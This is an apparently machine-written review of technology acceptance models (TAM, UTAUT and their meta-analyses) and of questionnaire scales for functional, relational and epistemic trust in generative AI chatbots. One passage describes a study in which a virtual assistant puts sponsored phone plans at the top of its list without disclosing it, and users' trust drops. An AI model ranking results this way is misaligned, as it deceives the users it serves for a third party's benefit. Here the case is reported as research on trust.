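# Technology acceptance models and trust in generative AI: which constructs survive when relational and epistemic trust are added

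## What TAM and UTAUT claim, and what it means for a construct to survive

The technology acceptance model (TAM) predicts whether people will use a computer system from their answers to a questionnaire, and so does a later model, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems* (Davis, 1985), an MIT doctoral thesis, proposed TAM with office software in mind. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) merged TAM with seven rival models to make UTAUT. Researchers now put the same questions, lightly reworded, to users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and often add questions about trust.

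Both models use constructs, which are beliefs or attitudes that researchers cannot observe directly and so infer from answers to several questionnaire items. Adding trust is a problem because people may answer questions about trust much as they answer questions about whether the chatbot is useful.

### TAM

Davis saw that companies were spending heavily on systems their staff were free to ignore, and that they usually discovered the lack of interest only after installation. He proposed showing future users a prototype, hands-on or on videotape, and measuring immediately afterwards how motivated they were to use it. To test whether this could work, he surveyed 100 users in organizations and ran an experiment in which 40 MBA students tried two business-graphics programs.

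The model explains motivation by two beliefs. Usefulness is the belief that a system improves one's results, which for Davis meant job performance. Ease of use is the belief that using the system takes little effort. Ease of use also increases usefulness. Davis reasons that operating the system takes up part of the working day, so anyone who operates it faster gets more done. In the model, usefulness does not affect ease of use. Everything else about a system, including its design features, affects use only by changing one of the two beliefs.

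In the thesis the beliefs shaped an attitude towards using the system, and the attitude determined use. Later versions dropped attitude and put intention, a person's stated plan to use the system, in its place. The core of that later TAM fits in two regression equations:

Usefulness = a × Ease of use + error

Intention = b × Usefulness + c × Ease of use + error

Intention then predicts use. The researcher estimates the weights a, b and c from the answers, and the error terms represent whatever the predictors don't explain. These estimates mean little without good scales for the constructs. Davis supplied such scales in 1989 in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, complaining that most measures then in use had not been validated.

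### UTAUT and UTAUT2

By 2003 the field had eight prominent models with a total of 32 constructs, many of them near-duplicates. Venkatesh and colleagues merged five of these (perceived usefulness, job-fit, relative advantage and two more) into one usefulness construct, and merged the ease-of-use constructs into another. They also kept social influence, the belief that people who matter to the user expect them to use the system, and facilitating conditions, the belief that the resources and support needed to use it are available. The table gives one item for each construct from the 2003 questionnaire.

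| Construct | Name in TAM or UTAUT | One item | What it predicts in UTAUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Perceived usefulness (TAM), performance expectancy (UTAUT) | "Using the system increases my productivity." | Intention |
| Ease of use | Perceived ease of use (TAM), effort expectancy (UTAUT) | "I would find the system easy to use." | Intention |
| Social influence | Social influence (UTAUT) | "People who are important to me think that I should use the system." | Intention |
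| Facilitating conditions | Facilitating conditions (UTAUT) | "I have the resources necessary to use the system." | Use |
| Intention | Behavioral intention (both) | "I plan to use the system in the next n months." | Use |

Use itself has no item, because the researchers took it from system logs.

In UTAUT, age, gender, experience with the system and whether use is voluntary are moderators, meaning they make the links between other variables stronger or weaker. Usefulness affects intention more among men and younger workers, while ease of use affects it more among women, older workers and beginners. Social influence has a stronger effect on intention among women and older workers, when the employer requires use, and in the early weeks. When Venkatesh and colleagues left the moderators out of the analysis, they found no significant effect of social influence. Facilitating conditions affected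 use only among older workers who already had some experience. UTAUT's claims are therefore conditional, and the model gives little reason to expect a direct link from social influence to intention for a student who opens a chatbot by choice.

Several items reflect the model's workplace origins. One usefulness item concerns the chance of getting a raise, and one social influence item asks whether senior management has been helpful. In 2012 Venkatesh and two new co-authors adapted the model to consumers. Their version, UTAUT2, adds hedonic motivation (the enjoyment of using the technology), price value (whether the benefits justify the cost) and habit. It links facilitating conditions directly to intention as well as to use, and it drops voluntariness, since consumers mostly choose for themselves.

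### How to read the numbers

In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, Pitts and Motamedi (2026) analysed survey answers from 229 undergraduates at a large public university in the United States. The students rated 24 statements, called items, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The four items for each construct form its scale, and the researcher combines each student's ratings on them into a single score.

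A correlation measures how closely two scores move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Usefulness and intention correlated at .80, ease of use and intention at .67, and usefulness and ease of use at .75. Each correlation describes one pair without accounting for any other variables.

A standardized path coefficient takes the other predictors into account. It gives the expected difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on a predictor and are alike on the others. When there are only two predictors, the correlations are enough to calculate it. For ease of use as a predictor of intention:

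c = (.672 − .799 × .746) ÷ (1 − .746²) = .17

The numerator starts from the correlation between ease of use and intention and removes the part that usefulness can account for. The same calculation for usefulness gives .67. With these figures in place, TAM for the 229 students reads:

Usefulness = .75 × Ease of use + error

Intention = .67 × Usefulness + .17 × Ease of use + error

The .17 is the direct effect of ease of use. The total effect adds the indirect effect through usefulness (.75 × .67) and comes to .67, which is the original correlation. Ease of use can therefore look minor or important depending on which of the two a study reports. "Effect" is the standard word in this literature, but the calculation does not establish causation, because the researcher chose the direction of the arrows before seeing any data.

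Explained variance (R²) is the share of the variation in an outcome across people that the predictors jointly account for. Here usefulness and ease of use account for about 65% of the variance in intention. When an outcome has a single predictor, R² is roughly the square of the correlation.

Most studies in this field estimate such equations inside a structural equation model, which links items to their constructs and the constructs to each other. Pitts and Motamedi, like Venkatesh and colleagues, used a variety called partial least squares, which computes a weighted score for each person on each construct and then runs regressions on the scores. Software usually reports whether a coefficient is statistically significant, meaning that an estimate so far from zero would rarely occur if the true value were zero.

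Pitts and Motamedi's full model added trust, social influence and enjoyment as predictors of intention. The coefficient for usefulness fell from .67 to .39, and the one for ease of use, at .14, was no longer significant. Both models used the same students' answers, and only the predictors differed. Comparing coefficients across studies therefore requires comparing their predictors first.

### Where trust goes

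TAM and UTAUT were both designed to explain use. Davis set aside the question of whether use improves performance, because a system cannot improve performance if nobody uses it. Trust is not among the 32 constructs that Venkatesh and colleagues reviewed, and none of the items they kept concerns whether the system's output is correct. That made sense for the systems they studied, such as an online meeting tool and an accounting package.

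Chatbots raise a different problem because users can neither predict their answers nor easily check them. Researchers have responded by extending the models. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a study of app-store reviews, notes that recent extensions of TAM include trust as a separate factor that matters more under uncertainty. Trust covers several things, including confidence that a system is capable, a sense that it cares, and willingness to accept its answers as knowledge. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) developed its scale from an initial 63 items taken from older measures of trust in machines and in people.

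Studies treat trust as a cause, a mediator or an outcome. As a cause, trust leads people to judge a chatbot more useful and therefore plan to use it, or to plan to use it whatever they think of its usefulness. As a mediator, trust develops when people find the tool useful and leads them to plan to use it. As an outcome, trust is predicted by usefulness, ease of use or social influence. These are different theories and need different regressions, even when the questionnaire is identical.

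In Pitts and Motamedi's model, trust is a cause, a mediator and an outcome. It predicts usefulness (.43) and ease of use (.35), but its path to intention (.08) is not significant. It also mediates between social influence and usefulness. Social influence is the only predictor of trust. The model explains 70% of the variance in intention but 34% of the variance in trust. Usefulness and ease of use explain none of the variance in trust, because the model treats them as effects of trust.

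The near-zero direct path from trust to intention is consistent with TAM. On Davis's account, any other factor should affect intention through usefulness and ease of use, so he would have predicted a trust effect that passes through them. A large direct path would be a problem for TAM, since it would mean that these two beliefs leave something out.

### Four tests of survival

A construct survives the addition of trust if it is distinct from related constructs, improves prediction when they are also in the model, has links to other constructs that are not merely products of wording or survey method, and relates to what people do. These tests apply to relational and epistemic trust as much as to usefulness and ease of use.

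Distinctness comes first because the other tests assume it. Researchers call it discriminant validity, evidence that two scales measure different things. For trust and usefulness, the definitions alone give reason to doubt it. Pitts and Motamedi describe trust in technology as covering functionality, reliability and helpfulness, and they define helpfulness as the belief that a system can assist effectively with a task. That is very close to the definition of usefulness. In their data the two scales correlated at .83, more strongly than either did with intention. If the students were in effect answering one question twice, there is no good way to tell which of the two constructs predicts intention.

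A construct can be distinct from the others in a model and still add nothing to it. Venkatesh and colleagues found this with attitude towards using a system when they tested the older acceptance models on 119 employees who had just been trained on systems they were free to use or ignore. Attitude had a coefficient of .55 when social influence was the only other predictor. In a model that also included usefulness and perceived control over using the system, attitude fell to .04 and usefulness had a coefficient of .56. They concluded that the earlier link was spurious and left attitude out of UTAUT. Trust could also prove redundant once the older constructs are included, or it could make one of them redundant.

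Incremental validity, or what a construct adds to a model, is usually measured by the rise in R² when the construct is included. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a scale-development study with 934 respondents, found that adding the trust score to a model containing only covariates raised the explained variance in how often people used AI by .089. The meaning of such an increase depends on the baseline. Testing whether trust survives requires a baseline that includes usefulness and ease of use, while trust must be in the baseline when usefulness is tested.

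Common method variance is correlation that arises because all the answers come from the same person, questionnaire and moment. Suppose two scales have nothing in common except that people who like AI in general agree a little more with every statement on both. If that general liking makes up a fifth of the variance in each score, the scales will correlate at .20. The student survey is exposed to this problem because it measured every construct, including intention, on the same form with the same five answer options. The Chinese study also warrants caution because its trust score explained far more additional variance in people's ratings of their own AI literacy (.446) than in how often they used AI (.089). Trust may really be more closely related to literacy, but the same pattern would appear if people who rated generously on one part of the form also did so on the next.

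The last test requires a measure of behaviour, because an intention is only what someone says they will do. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore took duration of use from system logs, and had the systems disconnect idle users after 5 to 15 minutes so that abandoned sessions would not count as work. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* likewise replaced self-reports with the actual use of an electronic mail system. For trust, though, even a perfect log of use may record the wrong behaviour. A student who opens a chatbot every day and checks each answer against the textbook would appear in the log as a much heavier user than one who opens it once, the night before a deadline, and hands in what it wrote. The behaviour that bears on trust is reliance, meaning whether the person acts on the output. A study has to record reliance separately, because people can rely on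 a system they do not trust.

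## How well TAM and UTAUT predicted use before generative AI

Among the beliefs in TAM and UTAUT, usefulness is the most reliably linked to intention, and intention predicts use moderately well. It is harder to say how much the models explain overall, because published figures for UTAUT and its descendants range from 38% to 74% of the variance in intention. Much of that spread comes from which predictors researchers included.

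### The early studies

Davis tested his 1989 scales on 152 users of four programs. Usefulness correlated at .63 with how much people reported using a program and at .85 with how much they expected to use it. The correlations for ease of use were .45 and .59. His regressions also supported the idea that ease of use influences usefulness. Participants reported both measures of use themselves, so the .85 correlation is between their opinion of a program and their own forecast of how much they would use it.

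Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, asked 107 MBA students whether they intended to use a word processor, first after a one-hour introduction and again 14 weeks later. The early intentions correlated at .35 with use at week 14, explaining about 12% of the variance. Intentions measured at week 14 correlated with use at .63, explaining about 40%. The lower figure is the fairer test of prediction, because by week 14 the students knew whether they were using the program and could report their intentions to match.

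Usefulness explained more than half of the variance in intention at the end of the study. Ease of use had a small effect that faded, and subjective norms had none. Attitude mediated only part of the influence of usefulness and ease of use, which helps explain why later versions of TAM left it out.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

Papers that use UTAUT often justify the choice by citing the 70% of variance in intention that it explained in 2003. Venkatesh and colleagues collected data in four organizations at three points over six months. In those data, the eight older models explained between 17% and 53% of the variance in intention, and UTAUT explained 69%. In two new organizations, UTAUT explained 70%. The 69% and 70% figures are adjusted R² values, which include a small deduction for each predictor because any extra predictor raises R² somewhat by chance.

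The equation behind the figure has many more terms than UTAUT's core beliefs, because moderators enter a regression as products. To let the weight of usefulness vary with age, the researcher adds usefulness × age as a predictor. Testing whether ease of use counts most for older women who are new to a system takes a product of four variables (ease of use × gender × age × experience). Richard Bagozzi, Davis's co-author in 1989 and later a critic of these models, counted 41 independent variables in UTAUT's equation for intention.

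In *The acceptance and use of a virtual learning environment in China*, Van Raaij and Schepers (2008) objected that UTAUT reaches its high R² only when its moderators are included, and they preferred TAM as the simpler model. Their study had only 45 participants, all in an executive MBA programme. Usefulness had a direct effect on use of the learning system, while ease of use and subjective norms affected use only through usefulness.

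In the 2012 study of UTAUT2, direct effects alone explained 44% of the variance in intention and 35% of the variance in use. Adding age, gender and experience as moderators raised these figures to 74% and 52%. The 70% figure therefore fairly describes the full 2003 model in the organizations where the researchers tested it, but it doesn't apply to studies that drop the moderators, as most do.

### Meta-UTAUT

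Dwivedi, Rana and colleagues (2017), in the meta-analysis *Re-examining the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, pooled 1,600 correlations from 162 studies that they found by searching the years 2003 to 2012. They averaged the correlations for each pair of constructs, giving larger samples more weight, and then fitted the model to the table of averages as if a single sample had answered every question.

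The meta-analysis corrected each correlation for unreliable measurement before averaging, because scales whose items agree poorly with one another understate the true link. At the average reliabilities in its data, the correction raises a correlation of .47 between usefulness and intention to .54, and the shared variance from 22% to 29%. Percentages of shared variance from such a meta-analysis therefore run higher than those from a single survey without the correction.

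Dwivedi and colleagues left out UTAUT's moderators, partly because few studies had reported them. Without them, the model's three direct predictors of intention explained 38% of its variance, with coefficients of .32 for usefulness, .27 for ease of use and .17 for social influence. Intention and facilitating conditions explained 21% of the variance in use.

The researchers made two main changes. They let facilitating conditions affect intention directly, and they brought back attitude, a person's positive or negative feeling about using the system, as a link between the four beliefs and both intention and use. The revised model, which others now call meta-UTAUT, explained 45% of the variance in intention and 27% of the variance in use. The results table seems to print several of the final coefficients beside the wrong paths, but they can be recalculated from the published correlations. Attitude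 has a coefficient of .37 for intention and .29 for use, while intention has a coefficient of only .20 for use.

With attitude in the model, the coefficient of usefulness for intention drops from .32 to .13. In the version where attitude depends on usefulness and ease of use, however, usefulness also has an indirect effect through attitude of .54 × .37, or .20, so its total effect is .33, almost unchanged. Attitude therefore mostly mediates the effect of usefulness. It also explains some additional variance in intention, because facilitating conditions account for only about one and a half of the seven extra points of explained variance.

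This result is hard to reconcile with the 2003 study, where attitude's coefficient fell to .04 once usefulness and perceived control were in the model. Venkatesh and colleagues measured all the variables on the same employees. But in the pooled table, the correlation between usefulness and intention comes from 134 studies, while the correlations between attitude and the four beliefs come from only about 20, whose researchers had chosen to measure attitude.

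### The 2022 meta-analysis

Blut, Chong and colleagues, including Venkatesh, analyzed a much larger dataset in *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)* (2022), with 25,619 effect sizes from 1,935 samples and 737,112 users in 77 countries. In their data, UTAUT2 explained 63% of the variance in intention and 36% of the variance in use. They then tested other constructs that researchers had added and kept the four that explained the most: compatibility (how well a technology fits a person's values, needs and past experience), education, personal innovativeness and cost. The extended model explained 74% of the variance in intention and 47% in use.

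The table gives the coefficients for intention from both meta-analyses. A dash means that the construct was not in the model.

| Predictor of intention | 162 studies, UTAUT | 162 studies, attitude added | 1,935 samples, UTAUT2 | 1,935 samples, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | .32 | .13 | .31 | .06 |
| Ease of use | .27 | .14 | .10 | −.17 |
| Social influence | .17 | .10 | −.05 | −.07 |
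| Facilitating conditions | — | .10 | −.04 | −.03 |
| Attitude | — | .37 | — | — |
| Enjoyment | — | — | .08 | .01 |
| Price value | — | — | .21 | .03 |
| Habit | — | — | .40 | .59 |
| Compatibility | — | — | — | .62 |
| Variance explained in intention | 38% | 45% | 63% | 74% |
| Variance explained in use | 21% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

The extended model also included education, innovativeness and cost, whose coefficients for intention were all .03 or smaller in absolute value. The coefficients for use were larger, at .13 for innovativeness and −.14 for cost.

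Blut and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that UTAUT is less robust than it has seemed. They argue that most researchers who apply it drop the moderators, and many drop some of the predictors. Those who extend the model usually add one or two variables without testing them alongside the full original set. Even many positive findings from these partial versions are therefore weak evidence for the theory as Venkatesh and colleagues wrote it, and they don't show whether an added variable improves on the original predictors.

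Leaving out predictors also tends to inflate the coefficients of the remaining ones. In the 2022 data, usefulness correlates with intention at .64, but its coefficient is .31 in a model with the other UTAUT2 constructs and .06 when the model also includes compatibility. A study that measured only usefulness and ease of use would have shown a strong effect of usefulness without revealing its overlap with the omitted predictors.

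The extended model has problems of its own, though. Its high R² depends heavily on one entry in the pooled table, the correlation of .21 between habit and compatibility. Each of them correlates at .66 with intention, and two strong predictors that barely overlap explain a great deal together:

R² = 2 × .66² ÷ (1 + .21) = .72

Habit and compatibility alone explain 72% of the variance in use, and the other nine constructs add about two percentage points. If habit correlated with compatibility at .45, as it does with usefulness, the two would explain 60%. The extended model also gives intention a negative coefficient for use (−.17). Taken literally, this means that people who plan to use a system more end up using it less than others with the same habits and sense of compatibility. A more likely explanation is that the correlations come from different sets of studies and are not fully consistent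 with each other.

The meta-analysis also had to draw on the partial studies it criticises. Its structural models contain no moderators, and the researchers could not examine voluntariness because most studies had not reported it. Neither the average age of a sample nor its share of women made a significant difference to the correlation between usefulness and intention, or between ease of use and intention. Comparing sample averages is a weak way to detect differences between individuals, but the result does not support the moderators on which the 70% depends.

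### The case for the models and the case against

In both meta-analyses, usefulness has the highest correlation with intention of the four original UTAUT beliefs (.54 in the smaller, .64 in the larger), and ease of use comes second at .51 in each. Usefulness also ranks first when the outcome is use. Blut and colleagues found few differences between employees and consumers. A manager choosing software can measure these beliefs with a dozen questions, and few alternatives offer as much for so little effort.

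The ranking of the predictors varies less across studies than the size of their correlations with intention. Blut and colleagues estimate that 80% of true correlations between usefulness and intention lie between .39 and .89, depending on the setting. Sampling error and similar artifacts account for only 3.5% of the variation between samples. A new study that finds a correlation of .45 or .85 therefore does not by itself show that a technology is unusual.

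In *The Legacy of the Technology Acceptance Model and a Proposal for a Paradigm Shift* (2007), Bagozzi objected that the models leave out why people act. Someone can agree that a program is useful and still have no reason to use it. TAM omits the person's goals and treats use as the end point, even though people use software to get something else done. He also thought TAM neglected groups, culture and how people regulate their own behaviour. In his view, UTAUT's 41 predictors added complexity without supplying the missing explanation.

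Benbasat and Barki, in *Quo Vadis TAM?* (2007), were more worried about TAM's effect on research. Researchers had repeatedly confirmed that usefulness matters but had spent little effort on what makes a system useful, which is what a designer needs to know. They thought the repetition gave an illusion of progress. Researchers had also extended TAM in so many ways that it was unclear which version was the accepted one.

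Venkatesh, Davis and Morris answered in the same year with *Dead or Alive?*, which defended technology adoption as a mature field with useful work still to do. TAM3, a 2008 extension, partly addressed the complaint about usefulness by including job relevance, output quality and how easily a user can demonstrate results as sources of usefulness. By 2022, Venkatesh and his co-authors agreed in principle with the calls to stop work on UTAUT in its original form, but they wanted researchers to start again from a revised version and pay more attention to context.

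The pooled data give Bagozzi some support. Intention and use correlate at .50 in the 2022 meta-analysis, so intention accounts for about a quarter of the variance in use, and the 80% range for the correlation runs from .17 to .83. In the UTAUT2 model, habit predicted use better than intention did (.37 against .20), which fits poorly with a theory that explains behaviour by people's plans. Many of the studies also measured use by asking people about it instead of recording it. These statistics cannot test Benbasat and Barki's main point, because a model could explain 90% of the variance in intention and still give a designer no idea what to change.

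### Current practice

Recent studies repeat many of the habits that Blut and colleagues criticized. Sadiq, Elias and Mohamed (2026), in *The Meta-analysis based Modified Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology*, started with 1,148 distinct papers that cite Dwivedi and colleagues and found only 36 that applied meta-UTAUT. The most common subject was mobile payment. All but one of the 36 collected data, nearly always with only a questionnaire.

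Meta-UTAUT has twelve paths between its constructs. Only one of the 36 studies, on online teaching, tested all twelve, and it found two of them not significant. The link to intention was significant in 27 of the 29 studies that tested it for attitude, 19 of 25 for usefulness and 14 of 24 for ease of use. Sadiq and colleagues call a predictor strong when at least 80% of its tests are significant, but this percentage doesn't measure the size of an effect, because significance also depends on sample size.

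Only 17 studies tested whether intention predicts use, and seven tested the direct path from attitude to use, which is the revised model's most distinctive claim. Most studies did not test whether attitude mediates anything, although that is the reason for including it. Researchers in 22 studies described their samples as narrow, for example because everyone came from one city or one institution, and those in seven named their sampling method, such as convenience sampling, as a weakness. The review repeats the claim that UTAUT explains 70% of the variance in intention without mentioning that the figure requires the moderators, which meta-UTAUT does not have.

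Researchers are also still adding variables to the model. Across the 36 studies, Sadiq and colleagues list 43 additions, most of which appear only once. Trust is the most common, in 13 studies. The review uses one definition of trust for all 13: the extent to which one party believes that another will fulfil its expectations in performing a specific action. That could describe confidence that a payment app will not lose someone's money, or confidence that a chatbot's answer is correct.

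## Choosing a measure of trust: functional, relational and epistemic

A researcher who adds trust to TAM or UTAUT has to choose a questionnaire, and trust questionnaires can measure very different things. Published scales include the statement that a system is dependable and the statement that AI is a close friend. Many people would agree with the first statement about ChatGPT but reject the second.

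Most scales for generative AI measure functional trust, relational trust or a mixture of the two. Functional trust is confidence that a system is capable and reliable. Relational trust is confidence based on perceived care, warmth and responsiveness. A few newer scales measure epistemic trust, which is willingness to accept a source's claims as knowledge without checking them all.

### Where the three kinds of trust come from

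Functional and relational trust come from research on trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed that people decide whether someone deserves trust by their ability (competence), benevolence (meaning well towards the people who depend on them) and integrity (keeping to principles that others accept). In this model, these three qualities are reasons to trust, and trust itself is the willingness to become vulnerable to the other party.

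Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, apply the same distinction to AI. They separate how trustworthy a system seems to a user from the user's trust, which is an attitude, and from reliance, which is behaviour. Most current scales do not clearly separate perceived trustworthiness from trust. For example, the item "The AI is reliable" measures a judgement about the system, but researchers count it towards a trust score.

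In 1995, Daniel McAllister divided trust between co-workers into cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on emotional bonds and care. The two correlated at .63 in his data. Functional and relational trust derive directly from them.

Benevolence and integrity are awkward to apply to software because software has no intentions. McKnight and colleagues (2011) therefore described trust in a specific technology in terms of functionality, reliability and helpfulness. Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015) distinguished human-like trust (competence, benevolence and integrity) from system-like trust (functionality, reliability and helpfulness). Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024) point out in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* that the human-like qualities matter more for technologies that people perceive as more human. A chatbot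 is software that holds conversations, so either list could apply, and most chatbot scales draw on both.

Epistemic trust has a separate history in philosophy, where John Hardwig argued in 1985 that people depend on others' knowledge because nobody has the time or ability to master every subject. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, start from this dependence and ask what would justify trust in AI systems that gather and produce knowledge. They propose demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous behaviors" as standards for the system. A questionnaire can show whether people trust a chatbot, but not whether that trust is justified.

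Psychologists treat epistemic trust partly as a personal trait. *Development and validation of a self-report measure of epistemic trust* (Campbell, Tanzer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as trust in communicated knowledge. The paper's Epistemic Trust, Mistrust and Credulity Questionnaire (ETMCQ) was developed in two studies of 500 and 705 participants. Separating trust from credulity is useful for research on chatbots, because a high score on an ordinary trust scale could reflect either. But the ETMCQ was not built to rate a particular chatbot, so it fits better as a background variable than as the trust construct in an acceptance model.

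### Scales with a functional and a relational part

The Human–AI Trust Scale (HAITS), from *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, is the most broadly based of the current scales. The researchers combined 63 items from older measures with nine from interviews and focus groups. They gave the items to 1,546 people in China and the United States and ran an exploratory factor analysis, which groups items that people answer in similar ways. Each group, or factor, is a candidate construct. After they removed weak and repetitive items, 22 remained in four factors. The same grouping fitted answers from another 1,426 people well in a confirmatory analysis.

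*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* started with 14 items on competence, benevolence, integrity, social-emotional responsiveness and transparency. The researchers piloted the items with 127 people and interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school. They then explored the factor structure in one half of their main survey sample (455 people) and tested it in the other (479 people). Ten items in three factors remained. The three-factor model fitted far better than a one-factor model, with a comparative fit index of .967 against .767 (values closer to 1 indicate better fit).

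| Scale | Factor | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAITS | Affective trust | 6 | "AI is my close friend" |
| HAITS | Competence trust | 6 | "I think that AI performs its role very well" |
| HAITS | Benevolence and integrity | 5 | "I could talk freely to AI and know that AI would want to listen" |
| HAITS | Perceived risk | 5 | "It is risky to interact with AI" |
| Chinese scale | Instrumental trust | 3 | "Generative AI tools have powerful capabilities" |
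| Chinese scale | Relational trust | 4 | "Generative AI tools can show care and warmth toward me" |
| Chinese scale | Transparency-grounded trust | 3 | "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs" |

Two American scales follow McAllister's division more closely. Shang and colleagues use 27 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as incompetent–competent and apathetic–empathetic, and respondents mark a point between the words in each pair. Eighteen pairs measure cognitive trust and nine measure affective trust. *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) presents the six-item Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI), which has two factors, named closeness and reliance. The researchers tried the index on simulated answers from GPT-4 before giving it to 1,000 Americans.

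The scales differ greatly in how well they separate functional from relational trust. The correlation between the two factors is .59 in HAITS, about .62 in the Chinese scale, .78 for the adjective pairs and .94 in TILLMI. At .94 the factors share 88% of their variance, so a single score would lose almost no information. In TILLMI's exploratory analysis, some criteria favoured one factor and others two, and De Duro and colleagues kept two partly on theoretical grounds.

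Much of this spread probably comes from the items. "AI is my close friend" is a strong claim that many satisfied users would reject, so answers to it can vary independently of competence ratings. TILLMI's closeness factor, by contrast, includes an item about investing time in better prompts, which a programmer with no feelings about a chatbot could agree with.

Affective and cognitive trust may rise and fall together even when a scale separates them well. Shang and colleagues showed 44 people two mock conversations about loneliness, designed to inspire different levels of affective trust. The warmer chatbot scored .95 points higher on the seven-point affective scale, but also .80 points higher on the cognitive scale. A study that measures only functional trust may therefore attribute an effect of warmth to competence. In a larger experiment with 168 participants, warmth raised general trust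 mainly when the chatbot seemed less competent.

The HAITS researchers also sorted the people in their second sample into six groups by how similar their answers were. About 54% scored high on every kind of trust and low on risk, 25% were moderate throughout, and 5% scored low on trust and high on risk. For these 83%, a single trust score would give much the same information as the separate factors. Only 6% combined high confidence in the system's competence with emotional distance, as one might expect of people who regard a chatbot as a good tool. Researchers need a large sample, or one chosen for variety, to learn much about that group.

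### Where benevolence and integrity end up

In HAITS, benevolence and integrity form a single factor, separate from competence. In the Chinese scale, two of the three benevolence items and both integrity items grouped with the competence items. Their loadings, which show how closely an item follows its factor, were between .42 and .59. The third benevolence item grouped with the items on emotional responsiveness. The researchers dropped the four items that had grouped with competence, so the final scale contains no item on honesty.

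The most likely reason is that the two studies used the same names for different things. Four of the five HAITS items concern confiding in the AI: it would listen, it would keep what the user told it private, it would not criticize the user in front of others and it would not find the user's worries silly. They come from a 1982 scale of trust in a specific person, and some still refer to the AI as "he/she". The Chinese integrity items concerned truthfulness and not deceiving the user. Users see only the answer, so an honest chatbot looks much like an accurate one to them, whereas discretion is easier to tell apart from skill.

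The adjective pairs support the same conclusion. "Honest" and "fair" loaded on cognitive trust (.69 and .66), while "empathetic" and "caring" loaded on affective trust (.99 and .88). The pairs malicious–benevolent, harmful–well-intentioned and insincere–sincere did not load clearly enough on either factor, so Shang and colleagues removed them. They also note that one earlier study counted benevolence and integrity as affective trust, while another counted them as cognitive trust.

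The number and form of the items probably contributed too. Two integrity items are too few to form a stable factor of their own, whereas the HAITS researchers started with 72 items. Their benevolence and integrity factor is also the weakest of the four. On average, it explains about 46% of the variance in its five items, below the customary minimum of 50%. The published figure is .589, but each published value seems to be a running average that includes the factors listed before it. Similar phrasing may account for some of the variance the items share.

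People react to integrity even when it doesn't appear as a separate factor. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave participants a story about a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans. In one version, the assistant put sponsored plans at the top without saying so. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 2.83 in that version and 5.09 when the assistant ranked plans by quality. Yet none of the three best items, which the researchers picked for a short version of the scale, concerned integrity. Researchers studying the effect of honesty may therefore do better to vary the system's honesty and measure overall trust than to look for an integrity score in a survey.

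### Items that measure something else

Two items in HAITS's competence factor, "The AI is efficient in that it works very quickly" and "I believe that AI has all the functionalities I would expect", would fit just as well in a usefulness scale. UTAUT already includes speed in its measure of usefulness. If a study puts competence and usefulness in one model, these items will raise the correlation between them regardless of how much respondents trust the AI.

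These two items also have the lowest loadings in the factor, at .57 and .63, compared with .76 to .80 for the others. Based on the published loadings, dropping them would lower the scale's reliability only from about .87 to .86. The four remaining items are still close to usefulness, since they include statements that AI is effective and performs its role well, so a researcher who drops the two still has to test for overlap.

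HAITS's competence factor also contains an epistemic trust item, "I can trust the information presented to me by AI", which has the highest loading of the six. Respondents apparently did not separate believing the output from rating the system as competent, or the questionnaire had too few items to show the difference. Either way, a HAITS competence score cannot serve as a purely functional measure in a study that also includes epistemic trust.

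The transparency items in the Chinese scale have a more serious problem, because all three begin with "I would trust generative AI tools more if". Agreeing shows that a person wants explanations or sources, but not whether they trust AI now or think it provides those things. People who trust AI completely and people who would never trust it both have little reason to agree.

The wording came from the interviews. One participant linked confidence in important information to sources that could be checked afterwards, and others described comparing AI answers with outside evidence. The researchers concluded that people make their trust conditional on being able to check, and they wrote that condition into the items. That is a sensible finding about how people use AI, but it makes a poor component of a trust score. The recommended total is the average of the three subscales:

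(4 instrumental + 4 relational + 2 transparency) ÷ 3 = 3.33

(2 instrumental + 3 relational + 5 transparency) ÷ 3 = 3.33

The two lines receive the same trust score, although the first could describe a contented user who doesn't care about sources and the second a sceptic who wants them badly.

The survey results are consistent with this reading. In a model with all three subscales, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for a narrower range of purposes than others who rated it as equally capable and warm. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* acknowledges that the conditional wording may capture a different process from the direct statements in the other subscales. A researcher can still use the three items to measure demand for transparency if the scores are left out of the trust total. To measure perceived transparency, the items would have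 to state that the chatbot explains its answers or provides sources.

TILLMI has a similar problem with the item "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine", which expresses both trust and caution. De Duro and colleagues found that people's answers to it differed from GPT-4's simulated ones, and they suspect that many people responded only to the opening clause about trust.

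### Scales for epistemic trust

Researchers have begun to publish scales for epistemic trust in AI itself, and these differ in content as much as the general trust scales do. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* surveys existing measures and lists three factors for the Trust in AI-Epistemic Scale (TAI-E) by Balázs (2026): epistemic authority, epistemic reliability and suspension of critical judgment. It lists six for the scale that Pandey and colleagues (2026) developed for higher education: trustworthiness, contextual influences, dependability and safety, predictability and transparency, performance expectations, and user control.

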